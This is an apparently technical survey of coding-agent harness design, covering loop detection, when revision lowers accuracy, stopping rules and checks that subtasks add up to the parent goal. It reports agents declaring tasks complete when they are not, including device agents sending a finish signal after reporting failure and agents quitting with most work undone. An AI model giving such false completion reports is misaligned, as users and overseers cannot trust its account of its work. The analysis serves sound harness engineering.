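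Hou and colleagues recommend a turn limit for every run, caps and timeouts on retries, and a maximum size for the message history. A developer can test these limits by replacing the model with a short script that always requests another tool call. If the run never stops, the harness has no working limit on that path.

### Detecting an agent that is stuck

An agent can stay within all its limits and still achieve nothing. No one can predict this from the source code, so a harness has to check for signs of it during the run.

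Roitman gives a simple rule. The harness computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each tool call and its arguments. It reports a loop if two calls i and j, with i before j, satisfy

hash(action_i) = hash(action_j) and j − i ≤ W,

where W is the number of steps it looks back. Applied literally, this rule would flag the CSV agent for running the same test command after each edit, which is what a careful agent should do.

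Working detectors are therefore more tolerant. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) sends a reminder only after five identical calls in a row. Any change in the arguments ends the streak, so an agent can read a long file in sections without triggering the reminder. OpenHands' *agent stuck detector* also compares results. It looks for the same action and result four times, the same action ending in an error three times, or two action-result pairs that alternate for six cycles.

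Comparing the results of repeated calls, not just the calls themselves, can prevent false alarms about loops. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counted any three consecutive identical calls as a loop and found them in 12.4% of one model's runs. In its example, the agent typed "HEAD NORTH" three times. That would be progress if each command took the agent to a new place, and only the replies would show whether it did.

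Each common signal can also appear when an agent is making slow but real progress:

| Signal | What it can catch | How it can misfire |
|---|---|---|
| The same call returns the same output | The agent keeps trying to open a file that does not exist | The agent is checking whether a long export job has finished |
| The same error returns | The agent keeps trying a fix that has no effect | The agent has repaired one of two faults behind the same failing test |
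| No file has changed for several steps | The agent keeps restating its plan | The agent is reading documentation to find the cause |
| Edits are getting smaller | The agent is polishing code that already works | The agent has finished a large rewrite and needs to correct one character |

PraisonAI advises developers whose agents legitimately poll a server to raise the thresholds of its *doom loop detection* or turn off the relevant detector. OpenHands enables its detector by default, while OpenRouter's *doom loop detection* is off unless the developer turns it on.

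Repetition alone is weak evidence that a run will fail. *TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 coding runs, of which 50 succeeded. An error recurred in 45 runs, including 36 of the successes and nine of the ten failures. The failure rate was 20% among runs with a repeated error and 17% overall. Stopping at the first repetition would have ended most of the successful runs.

The error-matching method is likely to raise some false alarms because it removes numbers from each message, so "120 of 500 rows match" and "480 of 500 rows match" would look the same. A stricter comparison can miss real loops, since a timestamp in the output can make every repetition look new.

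Repetition may be more informative in other settings. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), an agent chose which joint to act on at each step, and success rates were lower where repeated sequences of actions were more common (a correlation of −0.69). The repetition may not have caused the failures, since a harder problem could cause both.

Some systems have a model check a suspected loop before they intervene. *CANDID* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer screen. Its rules flag repeated actions in the same region of the screen, repeated scrolling or waiting, and alternation among a few actions. A model then has to confirm that the next action would continue a loop with no progress, because reading a long page also requires repeated scrolling.

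In Li and colleagues' system, a rule flags runs that repeat errors, produce dense error output, or are much longer than successful runs on the same codebase. A judge model then reviews a digest of the flagged run's latest 24 actions. If the judge confidently classifies the agent as stuck, the harness warns the agent to try a different approach. The harness ends the run only if the pattern returns and the judge again finds the agent stuck. A separate rule can force a stop on extremely long runs that show several signs of stalling at once.

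This system redirected the agent in roughly one task in ten and ended fewer than one run in twenty. Used alone, it cut costs by 7.1% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 5.4% with Claude Opus 4.8. The success rate rose by 1.5 percentage points with Sonnet and fell by 1.4 with Opus, so the system's effect on success is unclear. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can mistake a hard but productive task for a loop.

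If a person is present, the harness can let them decide. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) first receives a warning about the repeated call. If it makes the call again, the harness pauses and asks the user whether to allow it.

An agent stuck in a loop sometimes needs a way to stop, rather than advice to try something new. One agent in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* kept writing "I am giving up" without managing to end its run. A harness that detected this could have offered it an action to stop and report failure.

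### When revision lowers accuracy

An agent that revises its own result can lose it. By contrast, the VIGIL agent that kept moving after turning on a lamp only wasted steps, because the lamp stayed on.

Suppose each round of revision repairs a wrong answer with probability f = 0.2 and spoils a right one with probability s = 0.05. If a share a of the answers are right before a round, the share afterwards is

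a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × f.

Out of 100 answers of which 90 are right, one round spoils 4.5 on average and repairs 2, which leaves 87.5. Accuracy stops changing when the number spoiled equals the number repaired:

a × s = (1 − a) × f, which gives a = f / (f + s) = 0.2 / 0.25 = 80%.

After t rounds from a starting accuracy a₀, accuracy is

f / (f + s) + (1 − f − s)ᵗ × (a₀ − f / (f + s)).

| Starting accuracy | After 1 round | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 |
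|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.5% | 63.1% | 72.9% | 78.3% |
| 90% | 87.5% | 85.6% | 82.4% | 80.6% |

By the expected-value rule, revising answers that are 90% right would not be worthwhile here even if it were free.

Preventing an agent from spoiling right answers can help more than improving its repair of wrong ones. Doubling the repair rate to 0.4 raises the limit from 80% to 89%, but cutting the spoiling rate to 0.01 raises it to 95%. A harness can reduce spoiling by keeping the old version unless the new one does better on a reliable check. If right answers are never spoiled, accuracy tends to 100%, however slowly the agent repairs the wrong ones.

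Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this model in general form in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it on eight older language models and eight datasets. They estimated the starting accuracy and the two rates from a single round of revision, and the predicted curves closely matched the results of five actual rounds. When they changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy still converged to the same value.

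The experiments were simpler than most agents' work. To prompt each revision, the researchers repeated the question and showed the model only its latest answer, without test results or other feedback. An agent that reads an error message may have a much higher repair rate. The limit is also an average over questions, and a model may reliably correct its wrong answers to an easy question but reliably abandon the right answer to a hard one.

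### Asking a model whether to stop

In *TUMIX* (October 2025), Chen, Chen and colleagues tested whether a model can decide when revision should end. TUMIX gives a question to 15 agents that use the same model but different methods, such as writing code or searching the web. In each later round, every agent reads all the previous answers and writes a new one. A majority vote determines the final answer.

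On 2,500 difficult questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the agents' average accuracy with Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 21.1% in the first round to 28.7% in the second, then more slowly to 32.4% in the sixth. The share of questions that at least one agent answered correctly fell from 51.9% to 33.9%, because the agents converged on a shared answer and on many questions discarded a correct one. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, average accuracy rose in the second round and then declined.

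From the second round on, TUMIX lets the model decide whether to stop. Stopping this way achieved nearly the same accuracy as continuing, with 49% of the model calls and about 46% of the tokens. TUMIX requires at least two rounds because the model was overconfident and results were worse when it could stop after one.

The model is prompted to check whether the answers show a clear consensus and advised to call for another round if they differ. It is therefore judging agreement, which is easier to see than correctness, and 15 agents can agree on a wrong answer. A fixed rule that stopped when the majority answer stayed the same for two rounds had the same average accuracy across the three benchmarks, 72.3%. According to Chen and colleagues, asking the model had the advantage of needing about half as many calls.

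### Stopping when the meaning settles

In June 2026 Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tested a rule that does not require another model's opinion. One agent writes an answer, a second criticises it, and the first revises it, normally for six rounds. Software converts each draft into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the distance between successive drafts:

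d_t = 1 − cos(e_t, e_(t−1)),

where e_t is the embedding of draft t. The distance is 0 if the two embeddings point in the same direction. The loop stops when d_t stays below 0.06 for two rounds in a row.

An earlier version of the project included a claim that the drafts were mathematically guaranteed to converge. The claim relied on Banach's fixed-point theorem, which covers operations that always bring any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor. Repeating such an operation converges to the same point from any start. Shrivastava withdrew the claim because nobody has shown that a language model's revisions bring drafts closer together in this way, and because the same input can produce different drafts.

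The replacement theorem is much weaker. It proves only that the loop ends within a set maximum number of rounds, which the code enforces. In the experiments, the distance between drafts tended to fall, but it fell at every step in only about 5% of runs. Even a valid convergence theorem would not have shown that the final draft was correct, because an agent can settle on a wrong answer.

On 60 test questions that required combining facts from several passages, the rule stopped after 3.9 rounds on average and used 38% fewer tokens than six full rounds. A judge model scored quality from 0 to 1, and the score barely changed (a difference of −0.004). But returning the first draft saved 86% of the tokens and scored 0.700, compared with 0.670 after six rounds. That difference could be due to chance, but the results don't show that revision helped.

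A version that also consulted the judge after every round stopped earlier, after 2.4 rounds, but used 129% more tokens than the full loop because the judging itself used so many. Choosing the highest-scoring draft for each question would have raised quality to 0.785. Some of that gain is probably not real, because the judge's scores are noisy and picking the highest one favours drafts that were scored too high by chance. The questions also had short answers, and Shrivastava notes that longer writing might benefit more from revision.

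### A model that stopped too early

Merouani, Kara Bernou and Baghdadi found the opposite problem in *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (November 2025). Their system, ComPilot, uses a language model to suggest ways to reorganise a program's repeated calculations so that they run faster, such as running parts in parallel. A compiler, which turns code into a runnable program, checks that each change preserves the program's results. The system then measures the new running time and reports it to the model.

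The model can end the process with a command meaning it has no further suggestions. It often did so after a large improvement, apparently to avoid making things worse, or after several failures. The harness then prompted it to continue. On 150 test programs, with 40 runs each, the typical speedup after 30 attempts was 2.66 times. Runs matched this only if the harness kept the model going after it had tried to quit five times.

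Further attempts helped less, and 75 attempts gave a speedup of 3.06 times. Starting again also helped. The best of five separate runs of 30 attempts typically achieved 3.54 times, perhaps because a fresh run is less likely to get stuck on the same idea. In 2% of cases, the model kept trying to end until the conversation hit its length limit, so an instruction to continue needs a limit too.

More attempts helped here even though only 36.1% of the suggested changes could run. The system returns the fastest valid version it has found, so a bad suggestion wastes time but cannot replace a good result. In terms of the revision model, this system's spoiling rate is close to zero. TUMIX has no comparable check on whether a new answer is better, which is one reason its later rounds could discard correct answers.

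### Finding out which error a system makes

A designer first needs to save every version of the work, including those the agent later replaced. The designer can then score each version on a sample of tasks whose right results are known, and see when the best one appeared. Shrivastava used a similar method to compare stopping rules. He generated all six drafts for each question once, then applied every rule to the same drafts, so that random differences between runs could not affect the comparison.

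A designer can also calculate the repair and spoiling rates from saved versions. Suppose 160 of 200 first versions are right, and one revision repairs 8 of the 40 wrong ones but spoils 16 of the 160 right ones. The repair rate is 0.2 and the spoiling rate is 0.1. That single revision lowers accuracy from 80% to 76%, and the limit under repeated revision at these rates is 67%. This system should revise less or protect its earlier versions. Because the counts are small, the designer should test the system on more tasks before relying on the exact limit.

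Saved versions cannot show what would have happened if the agent had continued. To detect premature stops, the designer has to tell the agent to continue and see whether the result improves, as Merouani and colleagues did. The extra rounds should run on a copy so that they cannot damage finished work.

A no-progress detector needs a similar test. The designer can let a random sample of flagged runs continue up to a fixed limit and count how many succeed. If many do, the detector is stopping useful work. If almost none do, it could probably stop runs sooner.

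The designer should look at these results separately for different kinds of task, because an overall average could hide errors. The same agent may make short answers worse by revising them and stop working too early on code that it could still make faster.

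## Finished subtasks and an unmet parent goal

An agent can stop at the right moment on every subtask and still leave the whole job unfinished. The simplest rule for ending a job with several parts is to stop once the agent or a checker has marked every part as finished. Anthropic's feature list works this way, and so does a coding agent that stops because it has ticked off every entry in its plan.

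### From done marks to the parent goal

In the CSV job, let gᵢ be the condition that subtask i has to meet and G the success condition of the parent goal. Subtask i gets its done mark at time tᵢ, and the run ends at time T. Getting from the marks to the goal takes three steps:

1. Every mark is right: gᵢ held at time tᵢ.
2. Every result lasts: gᵢ still holds at time T.
3. The results are enough: if every gᵢ holds at T, then G holds at T.

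The job can fail at any of these steps.

| What goes wrong | Example from the CSV job | Step that fails |
|---|---|---|
| A done mark is false | The agent marks the endpoint as done without ever requesting a report | 1 |
| Later work undoes earlier work | While adding the button, the agent renames a database field, and the endpoint stops working | 2 |
| A result goes stale | A colleague adds a currency column to the reports, and the endpoint still exports the old columns | 2 |
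| The results do not fit together | The button sends the report's title, but the endpoint expects its number | 3 |
| A requirement belongs to no subtask | The export must respect each user's access rights, but no subtask mentions them | 3 |

Suppose the agent splits the job into twelve subtasks, and each done mark is right 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all twelve marks are right is

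0.97¹² ≈ 0.69.

If an agent is right 97% of the time when it marks a subtask finished, and its errors are independent, almost a third of jobs with twelve subtasks will contain at least one false mark. In practice, an agent that has misread the request may wrongly mark several subtasks in the same job, which concentrates the errors in fewer jobs. The chance that all twelve marks are right could be as low as 64%, if no two errors ever fall in the same job, or as high as 97%, if they always fall together. With independent errors, each mark would have to be right 99.6% of the time for all twelve to be right in 95% of jobs.

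A perfect checker would prevent only the failures caused by wrongly marking a subtask as done. It could correctly mark a report endpoint as done after a test request returns the right rows, but the mark would remain if the agent broke the endpoint an hour later by renaming a database field. The checker also would not test access rights, because no subtask requires them. Suppose each job has 12 subtasks with independent marking errors, every job with a false mark fails, and 90% of jobs with only correct marks meet the parent goal. Raising the accuracy of each mark from 97% to 99% would then raise the share of successful jobs from 62% to 80%, but even perfect marking would raise it only to 90%.

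Results can also fail to fit together in physical work. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a robot that grips a bottle well enough to fetch it, but in a way that is unsuitable for pouring. *Dittany* (2026) describes teams in which every agent may complete its assigned work while the combined outputs leave part of the user's request unresolved.

### SkillHorizon: local goals and whole tasks

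*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often finished subtasks add up to a finished task. Its benchmark has 1,050 tasks in seven simulated businesses, and a generator builds each task from interdependent subtasks. In the document business, for example, the agent has to publish linked pages, each using the current version of the pages it depends on, and revise the affected pages when a requirement changes.

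The benchmark divides each task into local goals, such as one finished page. When a run ends, a program counts how many local goals the final state satisfies. The task succeeds only if every local goal is met, along with some conditions that are not part of any local goal, such as freight deliveries in a logistics task.

A scripted reference run completed every task, so all of them are possible. The number of tokens in that run's tool calls and results determines a task's size. The limit on an agent's tool calls is the reference run's total plus half the number of its calls that carried out business operations.

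Five models attempted every task once, for a total of 5,250 runs. The first two result columns below are averages over the models.

| Task size (tokens) | Local goals met | Tasks that succeeded | Success among runs with at least 90% of local goals met | Success among runs with all local goals met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 64K | 90.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 99.7% |
| 64K–128K | 80.0% | 55.7% | 93.3% | 100.0% |
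| 128K–256K | 71.0% | 43.7% | 87.3% | 100.0% |
| 256K–512K | 57.5% | 33.6% | 83.1% | 100.0% |
| 512K–1M | 46.8% | 22.3% | 71.6% | 96.3% |

Meeting most local goals is a weaker sign of overall success on larger tasks. Among runs that met at least 90% of their local goals, the success rate fell from 95.3% on the smallest tasks to 71.6% on the largest. GPT-5.6 Sol met 85.8% of its local goals on the largest finance tasks but completed none of those tasks.

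Most of this fall comes from the local goals that agents missed. In the document business, an agent fails the task if it misses even one page. The smallest tasks have 6 to 10 pages, so an agent that finishes 90% of the pages has missed one at most. The largest have 52 to 105, so an agent can miss as many as ten and still reach 90%.

Of the runs that met every local goal, 2,424 succeeded and only 11 failed. Two of the failures were finance tasks, and the other nine were large field maintenance tasks. In this benchmark, the third step, from marks to goal, almost never failed on its own.

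An agent's own record of which subtasks are done is weaker evidence than these local goals. The program checks the final state, so a page that was correct earlier but has gone stale usually counts as unfinished. Many local goals also cover how a piece fits with the others. For example, a page counts only if its current publication matches its entry in the project tracker. The generator created these goals together with the task, whereas the CSV agent has to work out its own list of subtasks and may leave something out.

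The social-media business shows how a calculation can run successfully but produce a result that the next operation rejects. Agents ran scripts to calculate values for a campaign, then submitted the values to the next operation. Liu and colleagues found 24,713 submissions that matched the output of a script that had run successfully. The environment rejected 3,387 of them, mostly because the agent had not met the requirements for historical sources or because the values did not match the current load on an audience. The average rejection rate per run rose from 3.4% in the smallest tasks to 16.5% in the largest. An agent that marks a calculation as done when its script runs without an error would miss these problems.

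### Stopping with most of the work undone

Many agents in SkillHorizon stopped long before they had a nearly complete list. Liu and colleagues looked at failed runs that the agent ended by submitting a final answer, and for which they had data on both the local goals met and the tool allowance left. In 2.4% of these runs on the smallest tasks, the agent had met less than a quarter of the local goals and still had more than half of its tool allowance. On the largest tasks, the share was 54.0% (381 of 706).

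The result does not depend much on the threshold for the remaining allowance. For the largest tasks, the figure is 58.9% when counting runs with more than 40% of the allowance left, and 47.5% when counting runs with more than 60% left.

The harness asked each agent to confirm that it wanted to end the entire task. In one large document task, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a final answer after finishing 11 of 81 pages and using 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool calls. When asked to confirm, it submitted again without doing any more work. The harness had not yet shortened the conversation, so missing history cannot explain why it stopped early.

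These premature stops were not necessarily false successes, because the instructions told agents to state accurately what remained unfinished.

The harness seems to matter a lot. When Liu and colleagues reran 50 finance tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the success rate rose from 18% to 84%, and failed final answers fell from 38 to eight. Codex gave the model different tools and handled long conversations differently, and the model also ran through a different provider, so the comparison does not show which change caused the improvement. The stopping rates therefore describe a model in a particular harness, and a developer should not expect the same rates in another harness.

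### Several local finish signals

*DevicesWorld* (Li, Geng and colleagues, July 2026) tests agents across phones, Linux computers and simulated smart homes. One kind of task requires a note on a particular phone, a file on a computer and a scheduled job for a household appliance, and it succeeds only if all three are correct at the end. The benchmark has 6,140 tasks, and the researchers tested five agents on a fixed selection of them. The best agent completed 12.5% of those, and none completed a task that involved all three kinds of device.

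In 58.3% of failed runs, the agent declared the task complete, and in the rest it ran out of budget. Li and colleagues sorted the false declarations by their main cause. The most common cause, at 45.1%, was a result that existed but had the wrong content, such as a file with a missing field. In another 25.7%, the agent had worked on every kind of device involved, but at least two devices still failed their conditions.

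Li and colleagues trace this second group partly to agents that treated several local finish signals as proof that the whole task was complete. Other agents checked only the last thing they had done. The 25.7% figure covers both habits, so it does not show how often local signals alone misled an agent.

One of the five agents, UFO³, has a planner that hands subtasks to separate device agents. In some runs, a device agent reported that it had not created the required result but then sent the "FINISH" signal, and the planner counted the subtask as complete because the harness acted on the signal rather than the report. In other runs, the planner never created a subtask for something the user had asked for. These two problems accounted for 20.4% of UFO³'s false declarations. Omitted work made up a smaller share of false declarations for each of the other four agents.

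A harness could avoid the first problem by giving device agents separate signals for success and failure. To detect a required result that the planner left out, it would also need a list of every required result and the device each belongs on.

DevicesWorld is weaker evidence about nearly finished work than its failure categories might suggest. About 71% of failed runs satisfied none of the scored conditions, so most of them were not close to success.

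### Ending too early in teams of agents

When several agents share a job, one may have to rely on the others' reports that their parts are finished. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced MAST, an early taxonomy of how such systems fail, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* According to *MASIF* (2026), they analysed 1,642 records of runs from seven frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) lists the three groups these fall into: system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification.

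Four of the 14 failures listed in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) concern the end of a run. An agent may not know the conditions for ending, may end too early, may verify too little or not at all, or may verify wrongly and accept a bad result. *Maat* (2026) omits the frequencies of the individual failures because the published figures have changed between versions.

MAST is now mainly a starting point. Several taxonomies from 2026 extend it:

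- *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers teams whose members hold private information. It adds names for more specific failures, such as delegating work without using the result, filing the final result while a request to another agent is still outstanding, and detecting a problem without acting on it.
- *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) has 65 types of failure. Of the failures that its researchers collected from the code-sharing site GitHub, 63% belong to types with no counterpart in MAST, although MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents.
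- *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) generates a separate taxonomy for each system from records of its runs, since a failure between specialised roles cannot occur in a system that has no such roles.

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied teams of agents that debate a question until they settle on an answer. Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates (35% of each), but premature consensus appeared in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. The agents had treated agreement as a sign that the work was finished. Pitre and colleagues recommend checking whether the team has dealt with corrections and dissent before it finalises its answer. They used mostly small open-weight models, so the rates may differ for stronger ones.

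These taxonomies describe early endings in words. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DIG to Heal*, define one precisely enough for software to detect it during a run. Their agents have no fixed roles and pass tasks and results to each other as events. The harness records a graph with an arrow from each agent's activity to the events it produces, and from each event to the activity it triggers. Early termination occurs when an agent submits the final result while reachable work remains:

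early termination = a submission exists, and some unresolved event has no path of arrows leading to it.

"Reachable" here means that work is still pending in the graph, not that some sequence of actions could achieve the goal. Suppose one agent asks another to test the CSV export's access rights, and a third submits the export before anyone has dealt with the request. No path leads from the request to the submission, so the harness holds the submission back and reports the unresolved request to the submitting agent. The harness also detects when no work remains but no agent submits, and when an event never reaches any recipient.

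Yang and colleagues tested this on artificial jobs that agents could split, process and merge. They measured error as the share of the work missing from the submission plus the share done more than once. With six equally capable agents and a load that matched their total capacity, repairing the detected failures cut the average error from 0.100 to 0.017. At twice that load, the error fell only from 0.850 to 0.775. Each figure is an average of ten runs that varied widely. The harness also repaired several kinds of failure at once, so the check for early termination may account for only part of the gain. Runs with repair took longer in seven of the eight settings of this test.

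The graph can show that a request was forgotten, but not that another agent used a wrong result. If the team never created an event for access rights, the graph won't show that they were missed.

### Checks attached to each subtask

In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025) tested a way to mark subtasks as done more reliably. Their system, VeriMAP, has a planner that splits a task and writes checks for every subtask before the work starts. Some checks are short Python programs, and others are instructions for a judge model. A cheaper model then does each subtask without seeing the original task. The subtask counts as done only if it passes every check. If it still fails after three attempts, the planner writes a new plan and the work starts again.

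Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with the same kind of planning without checks, and with a generic check in which a judge model compares each result with the subtask's instruction. They used GPT-4.1 as the planner and GPT-4o mini as the worker, both much weaker than current models. The table shows the share of tasks each version got right. The last column is an estimate based on the published error rates for VeriMAP's checks.

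| Tasks | No checks | Generic check | VeriMAP | VeriMAP without replanning | Final answer right when all checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions needing several sources | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% | 75.4% | 78% |
| Short programs | 78.9% | 89.0% | 93.9% | 91.2% | 97% |
| Hard programs | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% | 31.1% | 45% |
| School mathematics | 57.2% | 87.0% | 93.6% | 89.2% | 94% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% | 32.0% | 42% |

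Checks written for each subtask did better than a generic check on all five sets of tasks, although the difference was tiny on the first. Much of the gain on hard problems came from replanning after a failure. Without it, VeriMAP solved 31.1% of the hard programming problems, only slightly more than the version with no checks.

The last column is the most relevant to the parent goal. On the olympiad problems, runs in which every subtask passed its checks gave the right final answer only about 42% of the time. This is partly because the system had already retried work that failed the checks, so the remaining errors were mostly ones the checks could not detect. Even when every subtask passes, a developer can't assume the final answer is correct.

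VeriMAP's stricter checks also rejected good work, failing more than half of the correct solutions on the hard programs. The results depend on the planner too. When Xu and colleagues used o3 or Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, VeriMAP did worse than the generic check on questions that needed several sources.

A subtask's check can sometimes catch a result that doesn't fit the rest of the task, if it can use results from other subtasks. One olympiad problem asked for a value of x that never solves an equation, whatever the value of a. The worker proposed 2 and −2, but −2 solves the equation for every a. The generic check accepted both values. VeriMAP's check on a later subtask, which also used the original equation from an earlier subtask, rejected −2.

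Other systems deliberately keep subtask checks narrow. *StructAgent* (2026), which operates a computer through its screen, instructs its verifier to judge only the current subgoal. This makes the subgoal easier to judge, but the verifier will not detect the omission if the plan leaves out access rights.

### A final check against the original request

The original request is the best place to look for a requirement that no subtask covers. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that keeps this request while the agent works through its subtasks. At the end, a verifier compares the product with the request, the subtasks' answers and the attached files. If the verifier finds a defect, the agent repairs that part and the verifier checks the product again.

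In one example, a user asked for changes to a slide presentation about the meanings of flowers. The agent finished the research subtask, but the editing subtask failed with a file error. The verifier detected that the presentation was missing. The agent then produced it from its earlier research, and the second check passed.

Zheng and colleagues tested the harness on 104 everyday tasks, and a judge model scored each result from 0 to 1. They independently turned on and off the step that splits tasks into subtasks and the final check.

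| Version | Average score | Average time | Tasks with full marks | Tasks with zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.771 | 27.6 minutes | 52 | 9 |
| Subtasks only | 0.804 | 38.1 minutes | 54 | 3 |
| Final check only | 0.804 | 29.7 minutes | 51 | 2 |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 minutes | 58 | 5 |

The final check alone improved the score as much as the subtasks alone and added much less time. Adding the check to the version with subtasks raised the score by another 1.7 points out of 100 but took about 15 more minutes per task.

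These differences are small enough that chance may explain part of them. With the final check alone, only about four of the 104 tasks went to repair, which could raise the average by at most about 3.9 points. For repairs alone to produce the reported gain of 3.3 points, nearly every one would have had to raise a task's score from zero to the maximum. Some of the gain therefore probably came from ordinary variation between runs.

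The verifier also missed many faults. With both parts switched on, it passed 95 results at the first attempt, but the benchmark's judge gave only 58 tasks full marks, so at least 37 of the results it passed fell short of full marks. It sent nine other results for repair, which succeeded for six and failed for three. A final check against the request seems useful mainly for catching gross omissions, such as a missing file.

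A harness can make the final check stricter by turning the request into a list of conditions at the start. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) does this and audits part of the list in every round. One task was to build the database program SQLite with a tool that records which lines of code run, and make it available from the command line. An ordinary agent did much of the work but missed a condition that the test required. The harness listed the conditions separately, including the program's location and whether the command line could find it, and checked each one. The list only helps if it is complete, and the model that writes it may overlook the same requirement as the model that plans the subtasks.

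Agents tend to do little of this checking on their own. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) found that single agents devoted the least effort to verification and left it until the end, when they had fewer chances to correct mistakes. Every successful run included verification, though this does not show that verification caused the success.

### Reopening finished subtasks

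A check at the end is of little use if the agent won't reopen finished subtasks. If a colleague adds a currency column to the reports after the agent has marked the endpoint done, the harness has to withdraw that mark, even though it was correct when the agent gave it.

In SkillHorizon's finance tasks, a change to a source invalidates the results that used it and any later results that depend on them, but unrelated work stays valid. A coding harness could apply the same rule by recording which files and results each subtask relied on. A new column would then reopen the subtasks for the endpoint and its tests, but not the one for the button, which only sends the report's number.

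Reopening everything would be simpler, but it would waste work and give the agent more chances to spoil good results. In SkillHorizon's document tasks, the reference runs went through 200 updates, each of which affected 2 to 29 published pages and left 3 to 56 others valid. An agent would have to redo the affected pages to avoid delivering stale ones, but in some tasks redoing every page would mostly repeat finished work.

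Withdrawing a subtask's finished mark does not guarantee that the agent will repair it. After a local goal failed a check, agents eventually got it to pass in 88.7% of cases in the smallest SkillHorizon tasks and 74.1% in the largest. In the largest tasks, they never rechecked 10.1% of the failed goals. The harness should therefore keep a reopened subtask open until its check passes or the agent reports that it cannot fix the problem.

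The VeriMAP and OneDayAgent ablations offer only indirect evidence for reopening just the affected subtasks, because neither compares that approach with redoing the whole job. VeriMAP starts again with a new plan after repeated failures, and replanning clearly helped it. OneDayAgent repairs only the defective part of its product.

Where checks take little time and compute, as with software tests, the harness can also rerun all of them on the final version. This would catch the renamed database field without any record of which subtask depended on which. It would miss the currency column, because the agent wrote the endpoint's test before the reports had that column, so the test would still pass. To catch that, the final check has to compare the exported file with the current report page.
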